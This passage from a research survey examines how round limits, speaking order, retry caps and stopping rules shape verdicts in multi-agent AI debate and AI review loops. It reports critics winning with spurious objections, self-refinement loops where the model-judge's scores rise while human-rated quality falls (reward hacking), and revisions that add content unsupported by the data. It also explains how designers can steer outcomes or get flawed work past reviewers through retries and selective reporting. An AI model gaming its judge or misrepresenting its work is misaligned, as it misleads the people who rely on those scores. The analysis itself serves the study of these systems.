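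Two other 2026 studies, which the DeepMind researchers summarise, only partly fit this pattern. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues generated several arguments at a time and kept the best, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but further optimising the critic through self-play added little.

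None of these training results shows how often changing the number of turns flips the judge's verdict. Each version of the DeepMind study trained its own model, so the judge saw different solutions as well as different debates. To isolate the effect of the round limit on verdicts, researchers would have to take one trained model's solutions and have the same judge rule on each after one, two and three turns.

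## How do round limits and speaking order change what groups of AI agents conclude?

In multi-agent debate, the agents produce the answer themselves, and each round lets them revise it after reading what the others wrote. The round limit sets how long they can influence each other, and the speaking order sets who influences whom first. When a judge decides the debate instead, extra rounds only change what the judge reads.

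### The usual procedure

Most systems follow roughly these steps:

1. Each agent (there are often three) answers the question alone and explains its answer.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and explanations.
3. Each agent keeps its answer or changes it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agents agree or reach the round limit, which is usually between two and five rounds.
5. The group's answer is whatever the agents agreed on, or the result of a vote, or the choice of a judge.

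In simultaneous discussion, all agents write at the same time and see only what the others wrote in earlier rounds. In turn-taking discussion, each agent also reads what earlier speakers wrote in the current round, so only the first agent's first answer is independent.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a turn-taking system in which a model invents three personas suited to the question and assigns one to each agent. The agents discuss the question for three rounds, then each writes a final answer and they vote. If the vote is tied, they discuss for another round and vote again. If there is still no winner at the round limit, the system uses the first agent's answer.

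### What happens when the agents don't agree

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost every system stops after a fixed number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at that point, some systems take a majority vote and some ask a judge. Tillmann reports that Xiong and colleagues tried both methods and the judge did better.

How much the fallback matters depends on how the group decides. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules using the same agents, copies of Meta's Llama 3. Three rules required agreement from a majority, two thirds or all of the agents, and four were types of vote. Under approval voting, which lets an agent vote for any number of answers, the group reached no decision in 59% of cases because agents often voted for every answer. If such a system fell back on the first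 agent's answer, that agent alone would decide most questions.

A lower round limit also leaves more cases to the fallback. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* reports discussions between pairs of models about 1,000 everyday dilemmas, with a limit of four rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed in the first round on 53.6% of dilemmas and still disagreed after the fourth on 17.4%. A one-round limit would have raised the share decided by a fallback from 17.4% to 46.4%. For GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share would have risen from 9.4% to 33.9%. A designer who likes the fallback's answer can therefore get it more often by setting a low limit, and can justify that limit as a way to reduce costs.

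### How accuracy changes with more rounds

The studies in Tillmann's review mostly found that accuracy rises for a few rounds and then levels off or falls, but they disagree about when. Xu and colleagues saw accuracy fall after the second round. Others found that it stopped improving after three, four or five rounds. Harder tasks tended to benefit from more discussion. Many of the studies gave no margins of error, and many stopped at three or four rounds, so the evidence about longer discussions is limited.

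One reason for a decline is that agents gradually move away from the original question, which Becker and colleagues call problem drift. Tillmann reports that in their analysis, discussion improved the first draft in about 0.5% of cases and worsened it in about 0.8%.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested limits from one to ten rounds. Three agents discussed questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and then voted. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds increased, but it jumped between nine and ten. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the jump may be chance. In a separate test, an agent could challenge the group's final answer and replace it, which works like an extra round. The replacements were no better overall, and on reasoning tasks they made the result worse in about 3% of cases. Adding agents helped slightly,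 so the researchers recommend adding agents rather than rounds.

The decision rule mattered much more than the number of rounds. On murder mysteries, groups of the smaller Llama model averaged 54.8% with voting and 28.4% with consensus. On hard knowledge questions, consensus did better, at 36.0% against 31.1%. However, groups reached consensus after 1.42 rounds on average, while voting took 3.38 because nobody could vote before the third round ended. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of voting from the effect of talking for longer.

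Average accuracy can also stay flat while the agents' answers change. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), Ki, Rudinger and colleagues had two small models discuss whether behaviour in short stories was acceptable in a given country. If the two still disagreed at the end, a larger model decided. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each round limit.

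| Round limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 63.1 |

Raising the limit from one round to two lowered Llama-3's accuracy by 5.1 points, so at least 5% of its answers changed. Final-answer accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The larger model scored 79.2% alone, so its decisions may have hidden much of the change. Neither Ki and colleagues nor Kaesberg and colleagues report how many of the groups' final answers changed with the limit.

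### The advantage of speaking first

In a turn-taking discussion, the first agent has more influence on the result than the others. *When Order Matters* measured this with groups of three agents, two running a weaker model and one running a stronger model. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on 798 difficult multiple-choice questions, with four rounds of discussion and a majority vote at the end. They ran every question twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

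The groups were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. On questions where the two models gave different answers on their own and the group chose one of those answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. These questions made up about 45% of the total, so speaking order changed the group's answer on at least nine questions in every 100, about four times the 2.4-point difference in accuracy.

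One question in the paper asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, a small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. The stronger model, answering alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke third, after both copies of the weaker model had chosen the thickness of the key, it adopted their answer and never mentioned its own. All three agents gave the wrong answer in every round. More rounds would probably not have helped, because the other agents never saw the right answer.

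The researchers then instructed the stronger model to challenge the others and not to change its answer without strong evidence. On the same question, the stronger model kept its answer, and both weaker agents adopted that answer in the second round. Across all the questions, this instruction raised accuracy by 1.6 points when the stronger model spoke last. An instruction to accommodate the others lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. A designer can influence the result through the agents' instructions as well as the order and number of turns.

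The researchers chose four rounds after a pilot test on 50 graduate-level science questions, in which accuracy and agreement rose quickly at first and had mostly levelled off by the fourth round. This is a reasonable way to choose a limit because it depends on when the results level off, not on which answers the designer prefers. These measures are averages, though, so individual answers may still have been changing.

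One partial remedy is to have every agent write an answer before reading any others. Kaesberg and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about 3 points. A stricter version, in which agents saw only each other's solutions from the previous round and couldn't discuss them, raised it by about 7 points. Independent drafts don't remove order effects entirely, though. *When Order Matters* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which agents read a list of independently written answers, and those near the end had more influence.

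### When the protocol changes the substance of the answer

The dilemma study used questions with no correct answers. The researchers took the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 that had most divided commenters. The models could blame the person asking, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

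When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. In its discussions with Gemini, it did so on six of the 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2%. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient model. Its first answers found the person asking not at fault in 79–85% of cases, compared with about 51% for Gemini. A designer who wanted lenient verdicts could have the models answer simultaneously and let the others adopt GPT-4.1's verdicts.

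Speaking order changed how often Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round. When they answered simultaneously, they agreed on 66.1% of the dilemmas. Agreement rose to nearly 90% when Claude spoke first, so GPT-4.1 seems to have followed Claude in about a quarter of the dilemmas. It fell to about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

The researchers' statistical model estimated that each matching verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds of a model giving that verdict by 9.2 for GPT-4.1, 5.2 for Gemini, and 1.03 for Claude, which is almost no effect. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, tended to move slightly away from verdicts it had just read. Steering a group by speaking order therefore requires knowing how each model reacts. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers ran each discussion only once, so some verdicts might change on a second run, but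 the overall differences between the protocols are too large for that to explain.

When the researchers told models to value agreement as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often, apparently because some swapped verdicts with each other. Agreement fell sharply when the researchers told them to focus on convincing the opponent.

A designer can also decide which agents keep talking. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three small models debated for two rounds to forecast how major events would affect US inflation. In one version, a judge model ranked the agents after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second. This brought the forecasts closer together than ordinary discussion did, but part of the effect may be arithmetic, because removing a forecast can reduce the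 spread without any agent changing its forecast. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the silenced agent may have been right.

#### One changed word in a committee

Groups can also reach different conclusions under the same protocol. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, studied a committee of five agents that spent 20 rounds choosing between three systems of universal health coverage. All five were copies of a small Qwen model that always wrote the most probable next word or word fragment, so the whole discussion was identical in every run.

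The researchers then slightly altered the model's internal state at a single point in the discussion. This changed the text that followed in 11.8% of trials when two words were almost equally likely at that point, and in none of 2,560 trials when one word was clearly favoured. They selected 15 cases in which the text had changed and let the committee finish its discussion. In four, the change affected the agents' preferences or decision, and in three of those the committee chose a different health system.

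The researchers chose the cases and caused the changes deliberately, so three out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. They also didn't compare 20 rounds with a shorter discussion, so the study can't show whether more rounds magnify small differences or give the agents time to return to the original decision. The result does mean that getting the same answer every time is weak evidence that the answer is stable. Someone testing whether the round limit flips verdicts should first check how easily a tiny change flips them at a single limit.

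### Two accounts of what discussion does

Theorists disagree about whether discussion should make a group more accurate. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) present two mathematical accounts and argue that each holds under different conditions.

In the first, by Hu and colleagues (2025), discussion pools evidence. Each question has a hidden concept behind it, such as the right way to solve a puzzle, and agents are unsure which concept applies. Each agent treats the others' answers as evidence about the concept and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent gives the right concept a probability of 40%, then reads an answer that is four times as likely if that concept is right. The odds go from 4:6 to 16:6, which raises the probability to 73%. If at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the right concept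 best, discussion can spread it through the group. Under some further conditions, the final answer is more likely to be right than a majority vote taken before the discussion.

This account assumes that agents' answers are independent once the concept is fixed, but real agents often break this assumption. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in the right answer, and two others give the same wrong answer, which each is twice as likely to give if the wrong concept applies. If the agent counts both answers as separate evidence, its confidence falls to 37% and it switches sides. But if the other two agents are copies of one model, the second answer adds almost nothing, and the agent's confidence should fall only to about 54%. The stronger model in the shaft example may have made this mistake.

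The second account, in *Debate or Vote* (2025), treats discussion as a martingale, meaning a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Each agent's belief works like a tally of votes for each answer, and the agent adds the others' answers to it. Suppose five agents each have a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, a belief of 60%. Each reads the other four agents' answers, of which 2.4 are right on average. The expected new tally is 8.4 out of 14, which is still 60%, so on average discussion doesn't move the agents towards the truth. In a particular discussion, though, an agent's belief rises to 71% if it reads four right answers and falls to 43% if it reads four wrong ones.

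Discussion makes agents more alike, since they read mostly the same answers. This can make a majority vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them all give the same answer every time, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time.

This result holds when the other agents are, on average, as confident in the right answer as the agent reading them. That condition fits groups made of copies of one model, such as those Kaesberg and colleagues tested, where longer discussion slightly reduced accuracy. It doesn't fit groups with one clearly better member, like those in the first-speaker experiments. An immediate vote in those groups would almost always have given the weaker model's answer, because its two copies answer alike, and would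 have been right only about 41% of the time. Discussion clearly spread good answers in these groups, which were right 66–69% of the time afterward, compared with 62% for the stronger model on its own.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that designers should use discussion only where it is likely to help. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults others only if it is uncertain, so the length of the discussion depends on the question.

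### Hidden anchors

Older models of how people influence each other treat discussion as averaging. If three people think a diagnosis is 50%, 55% and 60% likely, averaging keeps all of their estimates between 50% and 60%. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that AI agents often go outside the range they started with. Three copies of an AI model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, and each gave probabilities for its five most likely diseases. Over five more rounds, each agent read one other agent's answer and revised its own. In one discussion between copies of Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 60% to 93%, higher than any agent's starting estimate.

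In 77% of discussions between copies of Llama, agents gave the correct disease a probability more than 0.10 above the highest starting one. The same happened in about a quarter of discussions between copies of Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a belief built into the model that pulls each agent's answer towards it in every round, whatever the other agents write. Anchors estimated from some discussions predicted others much better than averaging did for Llama, but no better for the other two models. The anchors are inferred from the agents' answers, and nobody has found them inside the models.

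Under the martingale account, an agent can move beyond the starting range, for example from 60% to 71% after reading four right answers. But its expected change must be zero, so a predictable pull contradicts the account. A strong pull doesn't necessarily lead to the truth. Llama's groups moved the most and were the least accurate, favouring the correct disease at the end of 43% of discussions, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

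### What each account implies for the round limit

If discussion pools evidence and at least one agent has the right answer, more rounds should help the group reach it, so a designer who wants a wrong answer does best with a short limit. The speaking order may be a stronger tool, because it can eliminate the right answer in the first round. If every agent starts with the same mistake, no one has the right answer to share, and changing the limit won't correct the mistake.

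If discussion is a martingale, fixing the round limit in advance favours neither answer on average. The limit still matters because a longer discussion makes the agents more alike, which can weaken a vote, and leaves fewer cases for the fallback to decide. However, a designer who can stop the discussion midway, or run it at several limits and report only one, can benefit from fluctuations in individual cases.

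Hidden anchors would give the most power to a designer who has to fix the limit in advance. Suppose three agents all start at 0.60 on a claim, their anchors are at 0.93, and each round closes 34% of the remaining gap, about the average pull that Pokharel and Dantu estimated. Their belief rises to 0.71, 0.79, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.89 over five rounds. If the system accepts claims at 0.85, it rejects this one with a limit of three rounds and accepts it with a limit of four. A designer who had seen the same model discuss similar claims could predict this before the discussion began.

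## Does repeated review improve the work or only its score?

Repeated review often improves the work for a few rounds, mainly by adding missing evidence and clarifying the writing. But the reviewer's score can rise further than independent judges think the work deserves, and sometimes it rises when the work hasn't improved. A designer who allows enough attempts can also get a flawed piece through without any revision.

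### The cap on iterations

The writer and the reviewer in a review loop are often copies of the same model with different instructions. OpenAI's Codex loop repeats until the reviewers are satisfied, but according to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), a fixed cap on the number of rounds ends almost all such loops. When a loop reaches this cap, usually named "max_iterations", the program returns the latest draft even if the reviewer is not satisfied.

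The latest draft is not necessarily the best. Shrivastava ran a revision loop for six rounds on 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages, and a judge model scored every draft from 0 to 1. The first drafts averaged 0.700 and the sixth 0.670. The drop could be due to chance, but five rounds of revision brought no measurable gain and required processing about seven times as much text.

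Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have given an average of 0.785. Part of that gain is luck, because the judge was a small, erratic model and the highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high. The questions also had short answers, which left little to improve. Shrivastava tested a rule that ended the loop when the critic approved a draft, but the critic never approved one before the sixth round, so every exchange ran to the round limit.

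### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes a flawed piece 5% of the time, and the author resubmits it unchanged after each rejection. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the piece passes within five reviews is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Within ten reviews it is 40%. In general it is 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the chance of a wrong pass in one review and m is the number of reviews allowed.

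*Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the final certificate usually doesn't record m. The certificate looks the same whether a system allows one attempt or ten, although in this example allowing ten lets through eight times as many flawed pieces.

How much a passing review tells a reader depends heavily on how many times the work failed before. Suppose half of all submissions are flawed, and the reviewer passes sound work 90% of the time and flawed work about 5% of the time. A piece that passes its first review is 95% likely to be sound, but one that fails four reviews and passes the fifth, unchanged, is more than 99% likely to be flawed. Many review loops give the reviewer no memory of earlier rounds so that old scores won't bias new ones, but this also keeps the reviewer from seeing the earlier failures.

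Real reviews aren't independent, because a model may catch one kind of flaw every time and miss another every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore gives each piece of work its own chance of wrongly passing a review. The table shows the chance that a flawed piece eventually passes in three cases, each with an average chance of 5% of passing a single review.

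| Reviews allowed | Every flawed piece has a 5% chance each time | One in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none | One in twenty always passes, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |

When reviews share blind spots, retries do less to help a designer get a flawed piece passed, but requiring two passes also does less to keep flawed work out. Suppose each review passes one flawed piece in 20. If the reviews are independent, requiring two passes lets through one in 400, but if the same one in 20 passes every time, the second review catches nothing.

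AI reviewers seem to fall between these cases. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores for the same papers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. A second AI reviewer is therefore only partly independent of the first. Repeating a review can still change the score. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had four models each review the same papers three times, and for 40.5% of papers the three scores were not all the same.

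### What revision changes

The retry formula assumes that the work stays the same. *Odds Law* (2026) analyses a loop in which the writer produces a fresh draft after each rejection. Suppose half of all drafts are sound, and the reviewer passes 90% of sound drafts and 5% of flawed ones. Then 95% of the drafts that pass are sound, whether the cap is one attempt or ten. Raising the cap from one to ten only increases the share of tasks in which a draft passes, from 48% to almost all.

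This holds only if the tasks are equally hard. Suppose that on half of the tasks, only 1% of drafts are sound. Raising the cap from one attempt to ten then increases the share of passed drafts that are flawed from 14% to 30%, because most of the easy tasks pass early and the extra attempts go to the hard ones, where a pass is usually a mistake.

A writer who repairs an existing draft can also damage it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) works out that a review step helps only if it leads the writer to fix more errors than they introduce by responding to false alarms. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors and the writer fixes 80% of those, while the reviewer also objects to 10% of the correct parts and the writer spoils half of those. A draft that is 60% correct rises to 73% after one round and 80% after two, but a draft that is 90% correct falls slightly. Repairs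 and damage balance at about 89%, after which further rounds bring no net improvement. For quality to rise and then fall, the reviewing or rewriting has to get worse over time, for example because the remaining errors are harder to find and the reviewer still has to object to something.

In *AppliedScientist* (2026), Vats, Sharma and colleagues tested repeated review on 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had rejected 25 of them. Over five rounds, an AI system changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote each paper in response to an AI reviewer. It fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. *HLER* (2026), which describes a system that writes economics papers, reports the same pattern. Over two or three revisions, its reviewer's score for clarity rose by 2.1 points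 on a 10-point scale, and the score for novelty rose by 0.3.

In Vats and colleagues' loop, the reviewer that guided the revisions raised its average score from 5.37 to 6.53. A separate AI reviewer, whose comments the system never received, raised its average from 5.50 to 6.15. This suggests that much of the gain was real, though the separate reviewer's average rose only a little over half as much. Both gains are calculated from each paper's highest-scoring revision, which overstates them. The loop's own reviewer gave all 30 papers at least 6 at some point, compared with 12 before revision. The separate reviewer gave 19 papers at least 6, compared with 3 before.

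Whether revision seems to help can depend on the choice of judge. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models produce text with graded levels of plausibility, compared two judges' ratings of text from the same two models. Iterative revision raised the share of outputs in the top category from 28.3% to 74.8% according to a GPT judge, but lowered it from 51.7% to 48.7% according to a Qwen judge.

### When only the score improves

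*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both writer and judge. The model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, using its own feedback. Annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version on the same criteria without knowing which round it came from. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, a stronger model.

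A copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier exchange gave scores close to the human scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the conversation. The shared history seems to have caused much of the inflation, which suggests using a reviewer that sees only the current draft.

Later studies found that score gains can persist with such a reviewer. Hatzel and colleagues ran ten rounds of review and editing on 984 papers on language processing, using one Qwen model as both reviewer and editor. They varied what the editor could do and, for comparison, had the model repeatedly review the unchanged papers. The table compares each paper's first score with its last.

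| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the same paper reviewed again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Text edits, with no explicit ban on deeper changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Most of the score changes were noise, since scores changed almost as often when nobody edited the paper. Cosmetic edits still raised scores by a small but statistically significant amount. The effect was largest for papers that human reviewers had rejected, of which 42% scored higher after editing and 19% scored lower. Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores further, apparently because it seldom did so and mostly elaborated on the methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may also have created inconsistencies that the reviewer noticed. No human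 reviewed the edited papers, so some may have deserved higher scores for clearer writing. Baumann and colleagues found that a single AI rewrite also raised AI reviewers' scores, by 0.45 points on average.

### Model-written papers and a model reviewer

*LLM-REval* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference over six rounds. It used 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and papers that an AI system wrote from the same keywords. The system ran no experiments and wrote up predicted results instead. An AI reviewer scored all the papers and accepted those that averaged at least 6 out of 10. A model then revised the rejected papers using the reviews.

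In the first round, the reviewer accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. One revision raised the average score of the rejected papers from 5.79 to 6.09 for model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written ones, moving both averages above the pass mark. The reviewer had accepted all the model-written papers by round three, but 5% of the human-written ones still hadn't passed after round six.

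These results are better evidence about the reviewer than about the papers. Papers without any real measurements needed at most two revisions to pass. Li and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had most strongly favoured the model-written paper. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33.3%. The test was small and some of the 13 judges were co-authors, but the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers, which probably put those papers at a disadvantage.

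The average scores of the human-written papers that never passed stayed between 5.5 and 5.7 over five revisions, with no upward trend. Reviewers at the real conference had given these papers middling scores and accepted one of them. The low-scoring human-written papers often dealt with risks, bias or limitations, and the AI reviewer gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative wording. When a model polished 40% of the text in a set of human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

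Some of the revision was useful. Two of the researchers checked the model-written papers against the reviewer's original complaints and agreed that 81 problems had improved, fewer than half of those that editing could fix. They did not check whether people would have accepted the revised papers.

### Advice that improved and then got worse

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from data on 28 Japanese fields. Over ten rounds, the model ran further analyses and rewrote the advice. Twelve crop scientists and 14 AI models then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. They saw the versions in random order and did not know which round each came from.

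The average score from experts rose from 3.68 for the original to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early gains came from added detail. The original advised shallow flooding in hot periods, while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later versions grew longer and more abstract. They also discussed costs and returns, and both experts and models gave them higher marks for considering costs, although the data contained no economic information.

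The AI judges' average score rose from 4.78 to 6.21 after four rounds and fell to 5.18 after ten. They still rated the last version above the original, while the experts rated it far below. A designer who capped review at ten rounds and compared only the AI scores of the first and last versions would have reported an improvement.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also checked whether each AI judge could find the round at which quality peaked. They compared eight series of scores, one for each criterion and one for the average. The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the experts' peak on seven of the eight series. The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had also written the advice, did so on only one.

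The study followed only one chain of revisions on one farm's data, so the peak at round three may not carry over to other tasks. The best of the 14 judges may have led partly by luck. The writer's poor performance as a judge fits Pan and colleagues' finding that writer and judge can share the same mistakes. A loop can identify the peak only after producing a later, worse draft, so one that keeps only its latest draft can't return the best one.

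### What a cap can prevent

If a reviewer's mistakes vary from one review to the next, a cap on the number of reviews limits how much a designer can gain by trying again. The overall chance of wrongly passing flawed work can't exceed the chance in one review multiplied by the number of reviews allowed. To keep the overall chance at about 5% over ten reviews, the chance in each review must be only 0.5%. McPherson recommended the same kind of correction for repeated tests in medical trials.

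A low cap on rounds does little if the reviewer is lenient. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a review loop for proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope, capped at three iterations. Its reviewer accepted about 33% of first drafts and 99% after one revision. In a separate test, a single AI reviewer rejected only 58% of abstracts that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by deleting sentences and blurring numbers. A fuller version with two reviewers and extra checks rejected 47%. If the single reviewer's verdicts were independent, a damaged abstract would have an 80% chance of passing at least one of three reviews. The damaged abstracts came from successful proposals, so some still described good science, and the test may understate the reviewer's accuracy.

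If the reviewer's mistakes come from a stable preference, such as one for a certain style, resubmitting the same work helps little. Revising it to suit the reviewer can work within two or three rounds, as it did for the model-written papers in Li and colleagues' simulation. A cap of three rounds wouldn't prevent that, and a designer could easily defend the cap as a way to save money. But even a much higher cap doesn't guarantee a pass, as the rejected papers on risk and bias show.

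A cap also doesn't stop a designer from starting again. Three separate runs of a loop capped at five allow 15 reviews, which raises the chance of passing a flawed piece from 23% to 54% if each review independently has a 5% chance of passing it. The designer can also try several reviewers, or run the loop privately at several caps and publish only the version that passed. A certificate that the loop kept to its limit would be true in each case. An outsider judging such a pass needs to know the total number of reviews, including those in abandoned runs.

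A separate setting determines what happens to work that reaches the round limit without approval. If the program returns the last draft as finished, as Shrivastava's loop does, a lower limit lets more unapproved work through. If it marks the work as failed, a lower limit makes it harder for flawed work to pass, but also rejects sound work that needed another round.

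## Can stopping rules written in advance limit the designer's control?

A stopping rule fixed in advance prevents the designer from watching the exchange and ending it at a convenient moment. But the designer still chooses the rule, and modest changes to its settings can change when an exchange ends and who decides the answer.

### A sequential test for groups of agents

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to choose between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. After each round, a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions agree. A program calculates how likely that score is if the agents have converged and if they haven't, then adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to a running total.

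The exchange stops when the total reaches an upper threshold, which means consensus, or a lower one, which means no consensus. If α is the accepted chance of declaring consensus wrongly and β the accepted chance of missing a real one, the upper threshold is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is ln(β/(1 − α)). With both rates at 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94. If the total reaches neither threshold within a maximum number of rounds, eight in Morandi's tests, the system returns the best answer it has and marks the case as capped.

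Suppose the judge can only answer "agree" or "disagree", and says "agree" 80% of the time under real consensus and 40% of the time otherwise. Each "agree" is then twice as likely under real consensus and adds 0.69, while each "disagree" subtracts 1.10. Four "agree" answers in a row add up to 2.77, just short of the threshold, so the test needs five. The table shows how the cap affects this test if the rounds are independent.

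| Cap on rounds | Real consensus that the test detects | Other cases in which the test wrongly declares consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 1% |
| 7 | 59% | 2% |
| None | about 95% or more | about 5% or less |

With a cap of three rounds, the test can never find consensus, whatever the agents write. It can find a lack of consensus, because three "disagree" scores in a row bring the total to −3.30. All other exchanges end at the cap, and the answer then depends on how the system handles them.

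Morandi tried the test on 200 school maths problems and 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents and another copy of Claude as judge. He first set the scoring model for each kind of question using 40 separate questions. On the maths problems, the exchange lasted 1.01 rounds on average and 97% of the answers were correct, compared with 99% after five fixed rounds. The test used about a quarter as many model calls as the five rounds did, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

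On the knowledge questions, 99.5% of cases ran to the round cap. The judge's consensus score averaged 0.95 when the group was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so the test could barely use the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 94.2%, no better than an immediate vote, at about twice the cost of five fixed rounds. In Morandi's earlier simulation, which used assumed scores for the same kind of question, the test took 2.38 rounds on average and almost never reached the cap. The test's promised error rates depended on an assumption about the judge's scores that turned out to be wrong.

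### Tests that stay valid whenever someone stops

Another family of tests has error rates that hold however often someone looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains each test as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A bettor who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. If a win is announced only at 20 units, choosing when to stop therefore can't raise the chance of a false win above 1 in 20.

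Such a test would greatly weaken the designer in the Brocas–Carrillo model. In the example with signals that are right 60% of the time, approval needed a lead of only two signals, which 44% of false claims reached. If the judge instead requires evidence 20 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, the lead has to be eight, which fewer than 4% of false claims ever reach. True claims still pass eventually, but they need 40 signals on average, and none could pass in a debate capped at five rounds.

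The calculation also assumes that signals are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that debate rounds are not independent because agents respond to each other, and describes building such tests for AI deliberation as an open problem. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, solved an easier version, which involves sampling answers repeatedly from one model with the option to stop at any time. Their method certifies that an answer is the one the model gives most often, but that answer may still be wrong.

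### Why agreement is a poor signal

Many systems stop when the agents agree, which needs no statistics. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents come to agree on a wrong answer. Three different models debated multiple-choice questions in eight subjects for four rounds. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer. The share was 12.1% in maths and 34.8% in law. A rule that stops on agreement can't distinguish these cases from correct agreement.

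Groups often converge on the answer most of their members held at the start. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three that split two to one before the debate and were unanimous afterwards. The final answer matched the original majority in 73–83% of cases, and some of those majorities were wrong. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round removes most disagreement, and that most of the convergence comes from agents answering a second time and seeing the others' answers. Reading the full arguments added only 4.3 percentage points. A designer who chooses the agents, and so the likely majority, may not need to control when the debate stops.

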